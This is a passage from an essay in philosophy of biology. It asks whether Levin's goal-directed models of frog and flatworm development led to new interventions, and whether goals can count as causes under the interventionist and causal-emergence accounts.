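Tadpoles offer a clearer case of recovery. As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws have to move to new positions. In 2012, Vandenberg and colleagues, also working with Levin, reported that many tadpoles whose facial organs began in the wrong places developed largely normal faces. According to *Bioelectric networks*, a later review from Levin's work, the organs took new paths and moved different distances to reach the usual arrangement.

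Suppose an eye normally moves two millimetres forward, and an experimenter makes it start half a millimetre too far back. If it always moved two millimetres, it would also finish half a millimetre too far back. To finish in the right place, it has to move two and a half millimetres, so something must make the distance depend on where the eye is, as one would expect from a goal model.

A mechanistic model that includes feedback could also predict this correction. For instance, the eye might move until it meets a certain chemical signal from the nostril. Biologists also had older reasons to expect corrections. *Bioelectric networks* gives the example of an early human embryo that splits in two and forms complete twins instead of half-bodies. It also describes newts with abnormally large cells, which build a kidney tubule of the usual width from fewer cells. If the cells are large enough, a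 single cell bends round to form the tubule.

The experimenters created the disorder in the tadpoles' faces, and the tadpoles corrected it without anyone changing their goal. The experiments therefore don't supply a new way to bring about a chosen face. They matter to Levin because they suggest that a treatment might only have to start or assist a correction that the tissue can already make. Tadpoles don't correct every defect, however. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* concerns facial defects that persist, and notes that earlier work had left it unclear how tadpoles detect a defect or begin to remodel it. Until that is known, researchers can use a goal model to predict the face, but it gives them little guidance about how to help a tadpole that fails to produce it.

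In the experiments on extra eyes, researchers came closer to choosing an outcome. In 2012 Pai and colleagues reported that altering cell voltage could make frog embryos grow eyes outside the head. *Genome-wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change* describes how the same laboratory gave embryos the instructions for an ion channel that makes cells less electrically negative. Well-formed eyes grew throughout the body, a result that the "master" gene for eyes had not produced.

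The reason for trying voltage was again an observation about the mechanism. Cells in the region that will form an eye normally undergo a striking change in voltage. Pai, Vandenberg and colleagues (2012) found in *Neurally Derived Tissues in Xenopus laevis Embryos Exhibit a Consistent Bioelectrical Left-Right Asymmetry* that this change usually begins on the right. Biologists who know that a change accompanies eye formation can naturally ask whether producing a similar change elsewhere will make an eye, without crediting the cells with a goal.

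Yet the details were hard to predict. Experimenters could not simply have copied the normal change, because cells in a normal eye region become more negative, while the channel that produced extra eyes makes cells less negative. Levin can reasonably say that it helped to expect cells to build an entire eye once they received a suitable signal. But a complete eye shows only that the signal triggered its growth. To test whether the cells had the eye as a goal, someone would have to remove part of it and see whether the tissue restored it, as with the gall on a leaf.

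### A brain treatment from a simulation

One intervention protected frog embryos from brain damage caused by nicotine. In *HCN2 Rescues brain defects by enforcing endogenous voltage pre-patterns*, Pai, Pietak and colleagues (2018) exposed embryos to nicotine while their brains were forming. They gave some embryos the instructions for making HCN2, an ion channel best known from the adult heart and nervous system, and gave others a disabled version of the channel. They ran three experiments, each with more than 50 embryos per group, and examined the brains once the embryos had become swimming tadpoles.

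The researchers also tested whether tadpoles could learn to avoid red light. A machine lit half of each dish red and half blue, and shocked the tadpole whenever it entered the red half. A tadpole counted as having learned if, after training, it spent less than 40 per cent of its time in the red half with the shocks turned off.

| Embryos | Major brain defects | Tadpoles that learned |
|---|---|---|
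| Untreated | About 7% | 25 of 25 |
| Nicotine | About 60% | 3 of 26 |
| Nicotine and HCN2 | About 6% | 17 of 20 |
| Nicotine and disabled HCN2 | About 70% | Not tested |

The learning test probably understates the harm from nicotine because, of the tadpoles exposed to it, the researchers tested only those that looked healthy. The disabled channel is an important control because it shows that the injection itself didn't protect the embryos and that the channel had to pass ions to do so.

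Pai and colleagues found the treatment with a computer simulation of ions moving through a sheet of cells. In a normal embryo, the cells that will form the brain are at about −50 millivolts and the surrounding cells at about −5. The simulation predicted that nicotine would make the brain region roughly 15 millivolts less negative, and measurements in embryos agreed. A channel that made every cell more negative would not have been a safe remedy, because earlier experiments had shown that the brain also develops badly if the surrounding cells are too negative.

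The researchers therefore simulated an imaginary channel that opened only in cells that were already quite negative and made those cells more negative. This strengthened the contrast without changing the surrounding cells. They then used the simulation to look for a real channel that would behave this way in the dilute water where frog embryos live, and found HCN2. Since HCN2 would stay closed wherever the embryo didn't need it, they could supply it to the whole embryo without targeting the brain.

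In embryos without nicotine, HCN2 made the brain region only about 15 millivolts more negative, rather than the predicted 30. It still reduced the rate of minor brain flaws in these otherwise healthy embryos from about 9 per cent to 1.5 per cent, as one might expect if it sharpened the normal pattern.

The simulation was a mechanistic model that represented ions, pumps and channels, but no goals of the embryo. It suggested a treatment that few people would have guessed, so on the discovery test, this experiment supports mechanistic models at least as strongly as it supports goal models.

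Levin could reply that someone had to decide what the simulation should be used to find. Pai and colleagues looked for a way to restore a voltage pattern and left the embryo to turn that pattern into a brain, rather than trying to correct each affected gene. This does resemble setting a thermostat instead of controlling the furnace directly. Two genes that help organise the brain had abnormal activity in 46 and 35 per cent of nicotine-exposed embryos, but in only 4 per cent of those that also received HCN2.

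But people can delegate work to a process that has no goal, as the roller-coaster builder does with gravity. *Nature's Electric Potential* describes the laboratory's earlier work, in which making cells more negative restored the brains of tadpoles with an overactive developmental gene called Notch. Someone who knew of that result could have tried to restore the voltage without supposing that the embryo was working toward anything. The two successes suggest that the same remedy might work against quite different causes of damage. A goal model would give reason to hope for that, but so would a mechanistic model in which voltage is a step that all these causes affect.

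The experiment is also weaker evidence of repair than the word "rescue" suggests. The researchers injected HCN2 when the embryos had only two cells, well before they added the nicotine. The channel seems to have kept the voltage pattern from collapsing, so the embryos may never have had a badly formed brain to correct. Pai and colleagues found that the treated brains were in normal proportion to the head, and suggested that the brain had used information from surrounding tissue. It may have, but we would also expect normal proportions if development had stayed on its usual course. The result therefore doesn't show that the goal changed, or clearly show that the embryos returned to the original goal on their own.

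### How much credit the goal models deserve

Levin's strongest claim is that rival views would not have suggested these experiments. The claim is therefore plausible for recutting the normal-looking flatworms, but weak for blocking gap junctions and for HCN2, where researchers recorded the mechanistic reasoning behind their experiments. The extra eyes are an intermediate case, because voltage was a mechanistic clue, but the expectation that cells would complete an eye may have encouraged researchers to follow it.

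The dates also make the claim hard to assess. Levin and Dennett published their essay in 2020, and Levin's long statement of his approach appeared in 2022, after all four experiments. Levin may have thought in these terms for years before then, and the 2017 paper refers to memory and target shapes. Still, people who describe old discoveries in the language of a new theory can easily come to believe that the theory produced them, and Levin himself distrusts explanations made after the fact.

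All four lines of work also come from one laboratory, which had unusual tools as well as an unusual theory. It had voltage-sensitive dyes, drugs that act on ion channels, and people who knew how to use them. A laboratory without these tools might have missed the experiments even if everyone in it had believed that tissues have goals. To separate the theory's contribution from that of the equipment, we would need laboratories that have one without the other.

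### What the critics dispute

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that the concept of agency has produced no empirical gain for biology. They accept that organisms behave as if they had goals, but think that natural selection and complicated feedback mechanisms explain this. Their example is a healing wound. In their view, saying that the tissue has the goal of closing the wound adds nothing, because nobody can measure the goal separately from the healing. It also doesn't predict when healing will fail. Studying the signals that control clotting, inflammation and cell division does help biologists predict and change the result.

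Much of this criticism targets a view that Levin doesn't hold. DiFrisco and Gawne say they are criticizing the idea that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Levin wants biologists to find the mechanisms by which tissues store and use information, and his laboratory builds simulations of them. DiFrisco and Gawne do address Levin's view when they reject the idea that simple cells have a small amount of cognition. They compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could already fly, only to a lesser degree. Even if this objection to his gradualism is right, a goal model could still lead to good experiments.

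Their claim that agency identifies no targets for experimental intervention bears directly on the discovery test. They also say that a goal can explain something only if biologists can link it to a detectable feature other than the outcome itself. The flatworm experiments may meet this requirement. The normal-looking worms had an unusual voltage in their tails before anyone cut them, and a drug that changes voltage almost eliminated the later two-headed regrowth. The investigators therefore no longer had to infer the goal from the finished animal alone.

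Durant and colleagues perturbed one variable and measured another, so DiFrisco and Gawne could accept this experiment as ordinary mechanistic biology. They could add that a worm regrowing two heads may be a case of an evolved mechanism misfiring, as when insects lay their eggs on a shiny car because it looks like water. This explains well why the worm regenerates something that natural selection presumably never favoured. But Levin's claim depends on whether thinking about a stored target helped the experimenters find the effect, which this explanation doesn't address.

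In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball defends the concept of agency on different grounds. He objects that DiFrisco and Gawne treat agency as a rival explanation when it is a phenomenon for biologists to explain. Photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing electrons along, but nobody concludes that the concept is useless. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not which way a hare will turn or whether a tired fox will give up. To learn that, biologists have to study how animals weigh hunger, danger and terrain.

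Ball also points out that biologists already write about cells correcting errors when they copy DNA or separate chromosomes. There can be an error only if some outcome counts as correct. I think this is a fair reply to anyone who wants to remove goals from biology altogether. But it supports studying agency, while DiFrisco and Gawne asked for research that the concept had improved. Ball lists questions that a theory of agency might raise, such as how an animal sustains a goal during a chase. He doesn't show that asking them has led to an intervention that mechanistic biologists would have missed.

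Bourrat and Barron address Levin's position most directly, because their article responds to the description of cells and tissues as "agents with agendas". They concede that goal models can prompt hypotheses, which is a large part of what Levin wants, but they also warn that such models may lead people to the wrong conclusions.

The flatworm work shows how a goal model could lead researchers to a useful experiment and then mislead them about the next one. The idea of a target gave them a reason to recut worms that looked healthy. But someone who took the idea too literally might then spend years looking for a stored plan of a two-headed body inside those worms. If the explanation that Durant and colleagues prefer is correct, there is no such plan, only a missing signal and competition between two ways of healing.

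### A fair comparison

A controlled comparison could do more to settle whether goal models lead to new interventions than further argument about old papers. The organisers would set an unsolved problem, give teams the same information and budget, and see which found new treatments. The problem might be to repair tadpole brains damaged by a poison other than nicotine. The organisers could require every treatment to start after the damage appeared, to make sure that they were testing repair.

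Levin doesn't propose to do without mechanisms, so testing goals alone against mechanisms alone would be unfair to him. A better test would give half the teams a good mechanistic model and the other half the same model plus a goal model. The mechanistic model should include voltage and feedback between tissues, as DiFrisco and Gawne would insist. Otherwise the teams with the goal model might do better only because the mechanistic model was out of date.

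The organisers should assign researchers to teams at random, so that the most inventive people don't all choose the theory they find exciting. Every team would need the same dyes, drugs and computer time. Enthusiastic supporters of each approach should train the team using it, since people excited by a new idea may work harder whether or not the idea is good. A computer could also pick treatments at random from the same list of drugs, to show how often chance alone would succeed.

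Each team would submit ten treatments, with its reasons for choosing them, before seeing any results. A separate laboratory would then test the treatments without knowing who had proposed them. At 150 embryos per treatment, about as many as Pai and colleagues used in each group, 40 teams would require up to 60,000 embryos. The number would fall if several teams proposed the same treatment, because the laboratory would test it only once.

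A treatment would succeed if it reduced brain defects by an amount fixed in advance and did so again in a second set of embryos. Novelty is harder to score, because a good idea often looks obvious once it has worked. Before the contest began, a panel of specialists could list every treatment they would try, and a successful treatment would count as a discovery only if it wasn't on the list. The organisers should report success and novelty separately, because patients need a treatment that works, whether or not it is original.

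The number of teams matters more than the number of embryos. Suppose 6 of 10 teams with the goal model made a discovery, compared with 2 of 10 without it. If the goal model made no difference and the same eight teams would have made discoveries anyway, random assignment would still put six or more of them in the goal-model group about one time in twelve. With 12 of 20 teams against 4 of 20, the chance would be about one in ninety.

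The written reasons would help show what the goal model contributed, because a team might have a goal model and never use it, or a mechanistic team might start describing the embryo as trying to build a brain. Judges who didn't know the results could mark where each proposal relied on a goal. For example, "restore this voltage because these genes respond to it" relies only on a mechanism, while "find out what the tissue will build next, even though it looks normal now" relies on the idea that the tissue has a goal.

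A contest lasting a few months would favour ideas that produce results quickly, but Levin and Resnik think a framework's fruitfulness shows only over decades. The organisers could partly allow for this by running several rounds, each with a new problem, and letting the teams keep what they had learned. If the goal model takes time to become useful, the gap between the two groups should grow with each round.

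## Whether changing a goal shows that the goal is a cause

If the teams with a goal model won such a contest, a sceptic could still say that the goal was only a helpful idea and that molecules alone caused what the tissue built. To answer this, Levin would have to show that a tissue's goal is among the causes of what it builds.

Successfully predicting a system's behaviour from a goal can't show that the goal causes the behaviour. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. The needle is reliable because low air pressure both moves it and brings the storm. A goal model that predicts well supports a weaker conclusion, that the system's behaviour has a real pattern. This is most of what Dennett claimed, although he also thought that experimenters could test such patterns for causal power.

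### Spraying electrons

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we can conclude more from intervention. Sankey (2012), in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, retells the story behind the argument. A friend told Hacking about a search for free quarks, in which physicists put an electric charge on a tiny niobium ball, altered the charge gradually and watched for a telltale change. When Hacking asked how they altered it, the friend said they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise the charge or electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

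Hacking meant the electrons and positrons, not the quarks. The physicists understood electrons well enough to use them as tools for studying something else. Hacking thought that arguments from predictive success would never settle what exists, because they cover only what people do as spectators of the world and leave out their ability to change it.

Animals' goals do well by this standard. An experimenter who trains pigeons with grain to find out what they can see is using their desire for grain as a tool to study something else, their vision.

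Hacking also held that people can believe in electrons without believing any complete theory of them. The philosopher Alan Musgrave compared this to believing in hobgoblins while having no opinion about what hobgoblins do. Sankey replies on Hacking's behalf that experimenters know a great deal about how electrons behave, even if every theory of what they are turns out to be false. Similarly, a biologist who says that a tissue has a goal should at least be able to say what state the tissue returns to and which disturbances it corrects.

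Semiconductors present a harder problem. When an electron is missing, the gap moves through the material much like a positively charged particle. Physicists call this gap a hole, and engineers control holes in transistors. Axel Gelfert argued that holes and other "quasi-particles" pass Hacking's test although they don't exist. *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010), a post on a physicist's blog, supports the reply of another philosopher, Falkenberg, that they are as real as the value of a share on the stock exchange. A fall in a share's value can ruin people, even though the value isn't a physical part of the company.

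A goal is more like a hole than an electron, since it depends on the arrangement of many other things. If Falkenberg is right, manipulating goals successfully would show that they are about as real as share values. Dennett claimed much the same for beliefs when he compared them to centres of gravity, so Levin can't use Hacking's argument to claim much more for goals than Dennett claimed for beliefs.

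### What counts as changing only the goal

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines a variable X as a direct cause of a variable Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable under consideration stays fixed. Baumgartner quotes this definition in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*.

Woodward puts four conditions on the intervention. Suppose somebody turns up a thermostat's dial to test whether the setting affects the room's temperature. The person must move the dial, and nothing else may determine its position while they do. They must affect the temperature only through the dial, so they can't also shut a window. Finally, their decision to turn the dial must be unconnected with other causes of warmth. If they turned it up only on sunny days, they would mistake the sun's effect for the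 dial's.

Woodward stresses in *Downward Causation and Levels* that causes are not things but variables, which can take different values. So "the worm's goal" can't be a cause until someone specifies its possible values, such as a body with one head or a body with two.

Whether a goal can be a cause also depends on what "goal" refers to. It may refer to the future state that the system works toward. A room's being at 20 degrees at six o'clock can't light the furnace at five, and if the furnace breaks, the room will never reach that temperature. But "goal" may instead refer to the system's current setting of 20 degrees, which can cause the furnace to light.

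In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda denies that behaviour depends causally on goals. In Fulda's example, a cheetah turns left because the gazelle has jumped left and catching it requires a left turn. Fulda accepts that the cheetah would have acted differently if it had wanted something else, and that experimenters can demonstrate this by changing the goal or the circumstances. But Fulda says that mechanisms produce their effects, whereas goals *require* their means, so an experiment that changes an animal's goal confirms an explanation in terms of purpose, alongside the causal one. This makes sense for the future state, the caught gazelle, which may never exist. It doesn't rule out that the cheetah's present state of trying to catch the gazelle is a cause of the turn.

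John Campbell has extended Woodward's account to psychology. According to *campbell's causal control criteria* (2009), a blog post about a talk at Oxford, Campbell discussed the idea of a "control variable", with the volume of a sound as one example. A radio's volume depends on the state of many components, and someone could change it by adjusting any of them. But the knob changes the volume by orderly amounts and doesn't affect the station. Campbell used the idea against the view that causation is only a web of relations among microphysical facts. Such a web may be far too complicated to satisfy anyone who wants to know why something happened.

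A thermostat's dial is an excellent control variable, but the voltage of a flatworm's tissues has so far been a poor one. In the 2017 experiments, the drugs that added or removed a second head did so in only a minority of worms. Voltage can still be a cause under Woodward's definition, which counts a change in probability as an effect.

Woodward's second condition creates a problem with people because it cuts the variable off from its usual causes. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, discusses Campbell's claim that this "surgical" requirement means the account needs amending for psychology. A hypnotist who could implant a desire for a sofa would meet the requirement, but a friend who gives good reasons for buying one would not, because the reasons work only if the person weighs them against everything else they want and believe. Persuasion, which Levin recommends at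 the right-hand end of his axis, is therefore not an intervention in Woodward's strict sense. Yet Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, wants to explain how reasons can be causes, and it would be strange if the clearest examples of changing someone's mind were no evidence that they can be.

### Did the goal do the work, or its physical basis?

A more general difficulty is that nobody can change a goal without changing something physical. If a mouse eats its fill and stops wanting cheese, its brain has changed too. Philosophers say the mouse's desire *supervenes* on its physical state, which means the desire can't differ unless the physical state does. If the mouse then stays at the top of the hill, it is unclear whether the missing desire or the new brain state kept it there.

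The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the mouse's brain state, rather than its desire, makes its legs move. His exclusion argument starts from the principle that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The brain state is therefore enough to make the legs move. Suppose that the desire supervenes on the brain state but isn't identical to it. If the desire also moved the legs, the movement would have two sufficient causes, like the death of a man whom two assassins shoot at the same moment. That might happen occasionally, but it isn't credible that it happens every time an animal takes a step. So the desire does nothing to move the legs, and Kim called its "supposed causal contribution" to the physical effect "totally mysterious".

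The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* uses the name "Eleatic Principle" for the claim that to exist is to have causal powers. Anyone who accepts this principle must conclude that goals don't exist if they have no causal powers.

Some philosophers, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, hoped that Woodward's account would show that higher-level states can be causes. Baumgartner argues that it strengthens the case against them. To test whether the mouse's desire causes its movement, Woodward's definitions require an experimenter to change the desire while keeping the mouse's brain state fixed, because the brain state is another cause of the movement and doesn't act through the desire. Supervenience makes that impossible, so by Woodward's own definitions the desire isn't a cause. This argument doesn't need Kim's premise about assassins.

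Baumgartner doesn't believe this conclusion and takes the argument as a reason to give up one of its premises. One repair restricts Woodward's definition to cases in which such an intervention is possible. The mouse's desire might then be a cause, but we couldn't use the definition to find out. Another repair lets the brain state underlying the desire change along with it. Feeding the mouse then counts as an intervention on its desire, and if the mouse stays where it is, the desire passes the test. But we would see the same thing if the brain state were the only cause. Intervening can often distinguish two models that match every observation, as with the thermostat and the timer, but Baumgartner's two models, one with the desire as a cause and one without, also predict the same result for every intervention.

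Woodward prefers something like the second repair. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), he argues that exclusion arguments hold the wrong things fixed. Experimenters rightly control for a confounder, such as doctors' habit of giving a drug to the patients who stand to gain from it. But in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he denies that the physical basis of a higher-level variable is a confounder, because changing the variable already includes changing its basis in some suitable way.

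When people test whether something is a cause, they don't seem to require that its physical basis stay the same. Anyone can find out whether a heavier ship floats lower by loading more coal, even though this changes what is on board as well as the weight. But Baumgartner is also right that such a test can't show that the weight is an extra cause, pushing the ship down in addition to the coal. By the same reasoning, no intervention can show that a goal has an effect in addition to that of its physical basis.

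Levin can avoid the worry that a goal and its physical basis compete as causes by using an option Kim himself left open. Kim suggested defining a property by its role and identifying it, in each particular case, with whatever physical state fills that role. In one thermostat the position of a screw fills the role of setpoint, and in another a number in a chip does. If the setpoint *is* the position of the screw, there aren't two causes to compete. Shapiro and Sober disliked this option because Kim thought it wouldn't work for conscious feelings. That matters less for goals, at least as Levin and Dennett use the word, because such goals don't require feelings and people already define them by what they do.

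The identification leaves open which description an investigator should use. Woodward answers that a higher-level variable counts as a cause only if it has nearly the same effect however the details beneath it are arranged. The temperature of a gas meets this condition, because a huge number of molecular arrangements give the same temperature and, in a vessel of fixed size, almost all of them give the same pressure. Total cholesterol meets it poorly, because raising it by a given amount may or may not harm the heart, depending on which kind of cholesterol has increased.

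When a variable passes the test, Woodward concludes only that investigators lose nothing by using it to explain that particular effect. A gas's temperature is enough to explain its pressure, but explaining how much heat it takes to warm the gas requires quantum mechanics. Woodward doesn't hold that the higher-level explanation is better than a complete lower-level one would be, though people often can't produce the lower-level one.

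### Ion channels, voltage and goals

Levin's laboratory at Tufts University answers a practical version of this problem on its website, which is whether its methods are still bottom-up control. The laboratory says it communicates with tissues instead of micromanaging them, but its techniques act on ion channels.

The laboratory replies that there is always a physical story to tell. Someone could describe computer programming as pressing keys, or an explanation as a series of air waves, and would miss everything important about either. The laboratory also argues that many different channels and types of ion produce the same effect "as long as you get the voltage right", and that the researchers knew which channels to target only because they understood that the cells were tracking the voltage pattern, not the identity of any channel.

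The original charge isn't very strong, because what someone touches can be quite different from what they are trying to change. A person who resets a thermostat has to push on a piece of plastic, but that doesn't make the reset an intervention on the plastic.

The first answer is good evidence that voltage is a cause. It meets Woodward's requirement that the effect be the same whatever produces the voltage. It also helps meet his condition that an intervention affect the result only through the voltage. Any one drug may have side effects, and one of those might have caused the second head. But if several channels that carry different ions all give the same result at the same voltage, a side effect could explain this only if they all shared it.

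However, the relation between channels and voltage differs from the one that worried Kim. Woodward discusses it in connection with the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse. Ions passing through the channels change a cell's voltage, which affects how readily the channels let ions through. To separate the two effects, Hodgkin and Huxley used the newly invented voltage clamp, which holds the membrane at whatever voltage the experimenter chooses, regardless of what the channels are doing. The channels then responded as the model predicted.

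Experimenters can set the channels and the voltage independently, and Woodward takes this as a sign that the two are distinct enough for one to cause the other, even though the channels are part of the membrane. Channels and voltage are therefore separate links in a causal chain. By contrast, nobody could change what a mouse wants while holding its whole physical state fixed.

The laboratory's first answer shows that voltage matters more than the choice of channel, but it shows nothing yet about goals. To make the same argument for a goal, experimenters would have to show that different physical changes have the same effect as long as they set the same target. This is easy with thermostats, because a room set to 20 degrees returns to that temperature after somebody opens a window, whether a screw or a chip stores the setting.

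Flatworms also grow extra heads when biologists reduce the protein beta-catenin. Suppose some of these worms had normal voltages but kept growing two heads whenever someone cut them in plain water. The two-headed target would then be a variable, and changing the voltage would be only one way to set it. If the two-headed form lasted only in worms with an altered voltage, it would be more natural to say that the voltage pattern *is* the target in these animals, provided that it acts as a setpoint.

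The second result wouldn't make the target any less of a cause. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks that Woodward and others were right to use interventions to answer Kim but were sidetracked by questions about how many physical forms a mental state can take. If a manufacturer had only ever used one kind of screw in its thermostats, their setpoints would still work.

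Evidence that voltage only triggers growth, without specifying what grows, would count against the idea that it stores a target. The worms that kept regrowing two heads suggest that voltage is more than a trigger, but a local rule could explain them without a target for the whole body. So far, the experiments are strong evidence that voltage is a cause and weaker evidence that it stores a goal.

The laboratory's second answer is that thinking at a higher level helps researchers find useful experiments. Understanding what cells respond to may well have helped the researchers choose which channels to try, but in the nicotine experiment, the "higher level" that guided their choice was electrical. Even if thinking about goals had guided it, this wouldn't show that goals are causes, because a model can lead researchers to a good experiment and still be wrong about why it works.

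### Can a higher level have more causal power?

Levin also cites the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's mathematical theory of causal emergence, on which a coarse description of a system can be causally stronger than a detailed one. If the theory is right, investigators can gain causal strength by moving to a higher level, whereas Woodward says only that they lose nothing.

The original theory measures causal strength by *effective information*. To find it, an investigator sets the system's present state by intervention, using every state equally often, and calculates how much information this state shares with the next one (*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*, 2023). Causal emergence occurs when effective information is higher for the coarse description of the system than for the detailed one.

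Imagine a house with three connected rooms on the ground floor and a sealed cellar. A mouse placed in any of the three rooms wanders, and an hour later it is equally likely to be in any of them. A mouse placed in the cellar stays there. One person places the mouse, and a second person looks an hour later and tries to work out where it started. The effective information, in bits, is

average of log₂(P(found here | placed there) ÷ P(found here))

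If the first person uses all four places equally often, the mouse also has a one-in-four chance of turning up in each of them. If the second person finds it in the cellar, they learn exactly where it started and gain log₂(1 ÷ ¼), or 2 bits, of information. If they find it in one of the rooms, they can only rule out the cellar as the starting place, and they gain log₂(⅓ ÷ ¼), or about 0.415 bits. They find it in a room three times out of four, so the average gain is ¾ × 0.415 + ¼ × 2, or about 0.81 bits.

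We can also describe the house as just two areas, the ground floor and the cellar, and use each half the time. The mouse is always still in the area where it started, so finding it there gives log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. The coarse description gives the higher number, although it contains less detail about the same mouse.

But the first person has also changed how they place the mouse. Under the detailed description it started in the cellar a quarter of the time, and under the coarse one, half the time. Suppose they keep the detailed description but use the three rooms with a probability of 1/6 each and the cellar with a probability of 1/2. Finding the mouse in a room is now worth log₂(⅓ ÷ ⅙), and finding it in the cellar log₂(1 ÷ ½). Both are 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit too. We can also go the other way and work out the coarse description's score when the mouse starts on the ground floor three-quarters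 of the time:

| Where the mouse starts | Four places | Two areas |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four places equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Ground floor and cellar equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two numbers in each row of the table are the same. Under the theory, this house shows emergence when the top-left number is compared with the bottom-right one, so the whole gain comes from the choice of interventions.

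*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) acknowledges a related criticism from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the overall effective information is no higher for the coarse description if investigators weight a system's states by how often they occur. The paper replies that gains still appear for individual transitions and under other measures of causation. The first part of the reply doesn't apply to this house, because for any one way of placing the mouse, each transition scores the same under both descriptions.

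The 2023 survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* reports a similar objection from the philosopher Dewhurst, who sees Hoel's theory as an account of explanation and not of "genuinely novel causal powers". The survey adds that there is no empirical reason to prefer using all states equally often. It also points out that the calculation requires knowing how the detailed states change and how to group them. Nobody knows either of these things for an embryo.

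*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) accepts that the first version of the theory depended on equal weights. It still recommends them, but says that the new version can detect emergence without them because it builds on more basic features of causation. Some gains could survive without equal weights. For example, a mouse placed in the kitchen will be there an hour later only a third of the time, whereas a mouse placed on the ground floor is certain to be on the ground floor. These probabilities stay the same however often anybody uses the cellar. But the second forecast is more reliable because it is less specific. "Somewhere in the house" would be just as reliable but useless, so any measure of this kind has to weigh reliability against detail.

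The coarse description has a practical advantage. Two people could use the mouse to send a yes-or-no message, and either description would let them send a full bit. With the detailed one, they would first have to discover that the three rooms are interchangeable and that they shouldn't use those rooms too often. They could skip that work if they already thought in terms of the ground floor and the cellar. Levin values goal models for saving this kind of work, but here the saving comes from grouping the rooms sensibly, and it would be the same if the mouse were a speck of dust in a draught.
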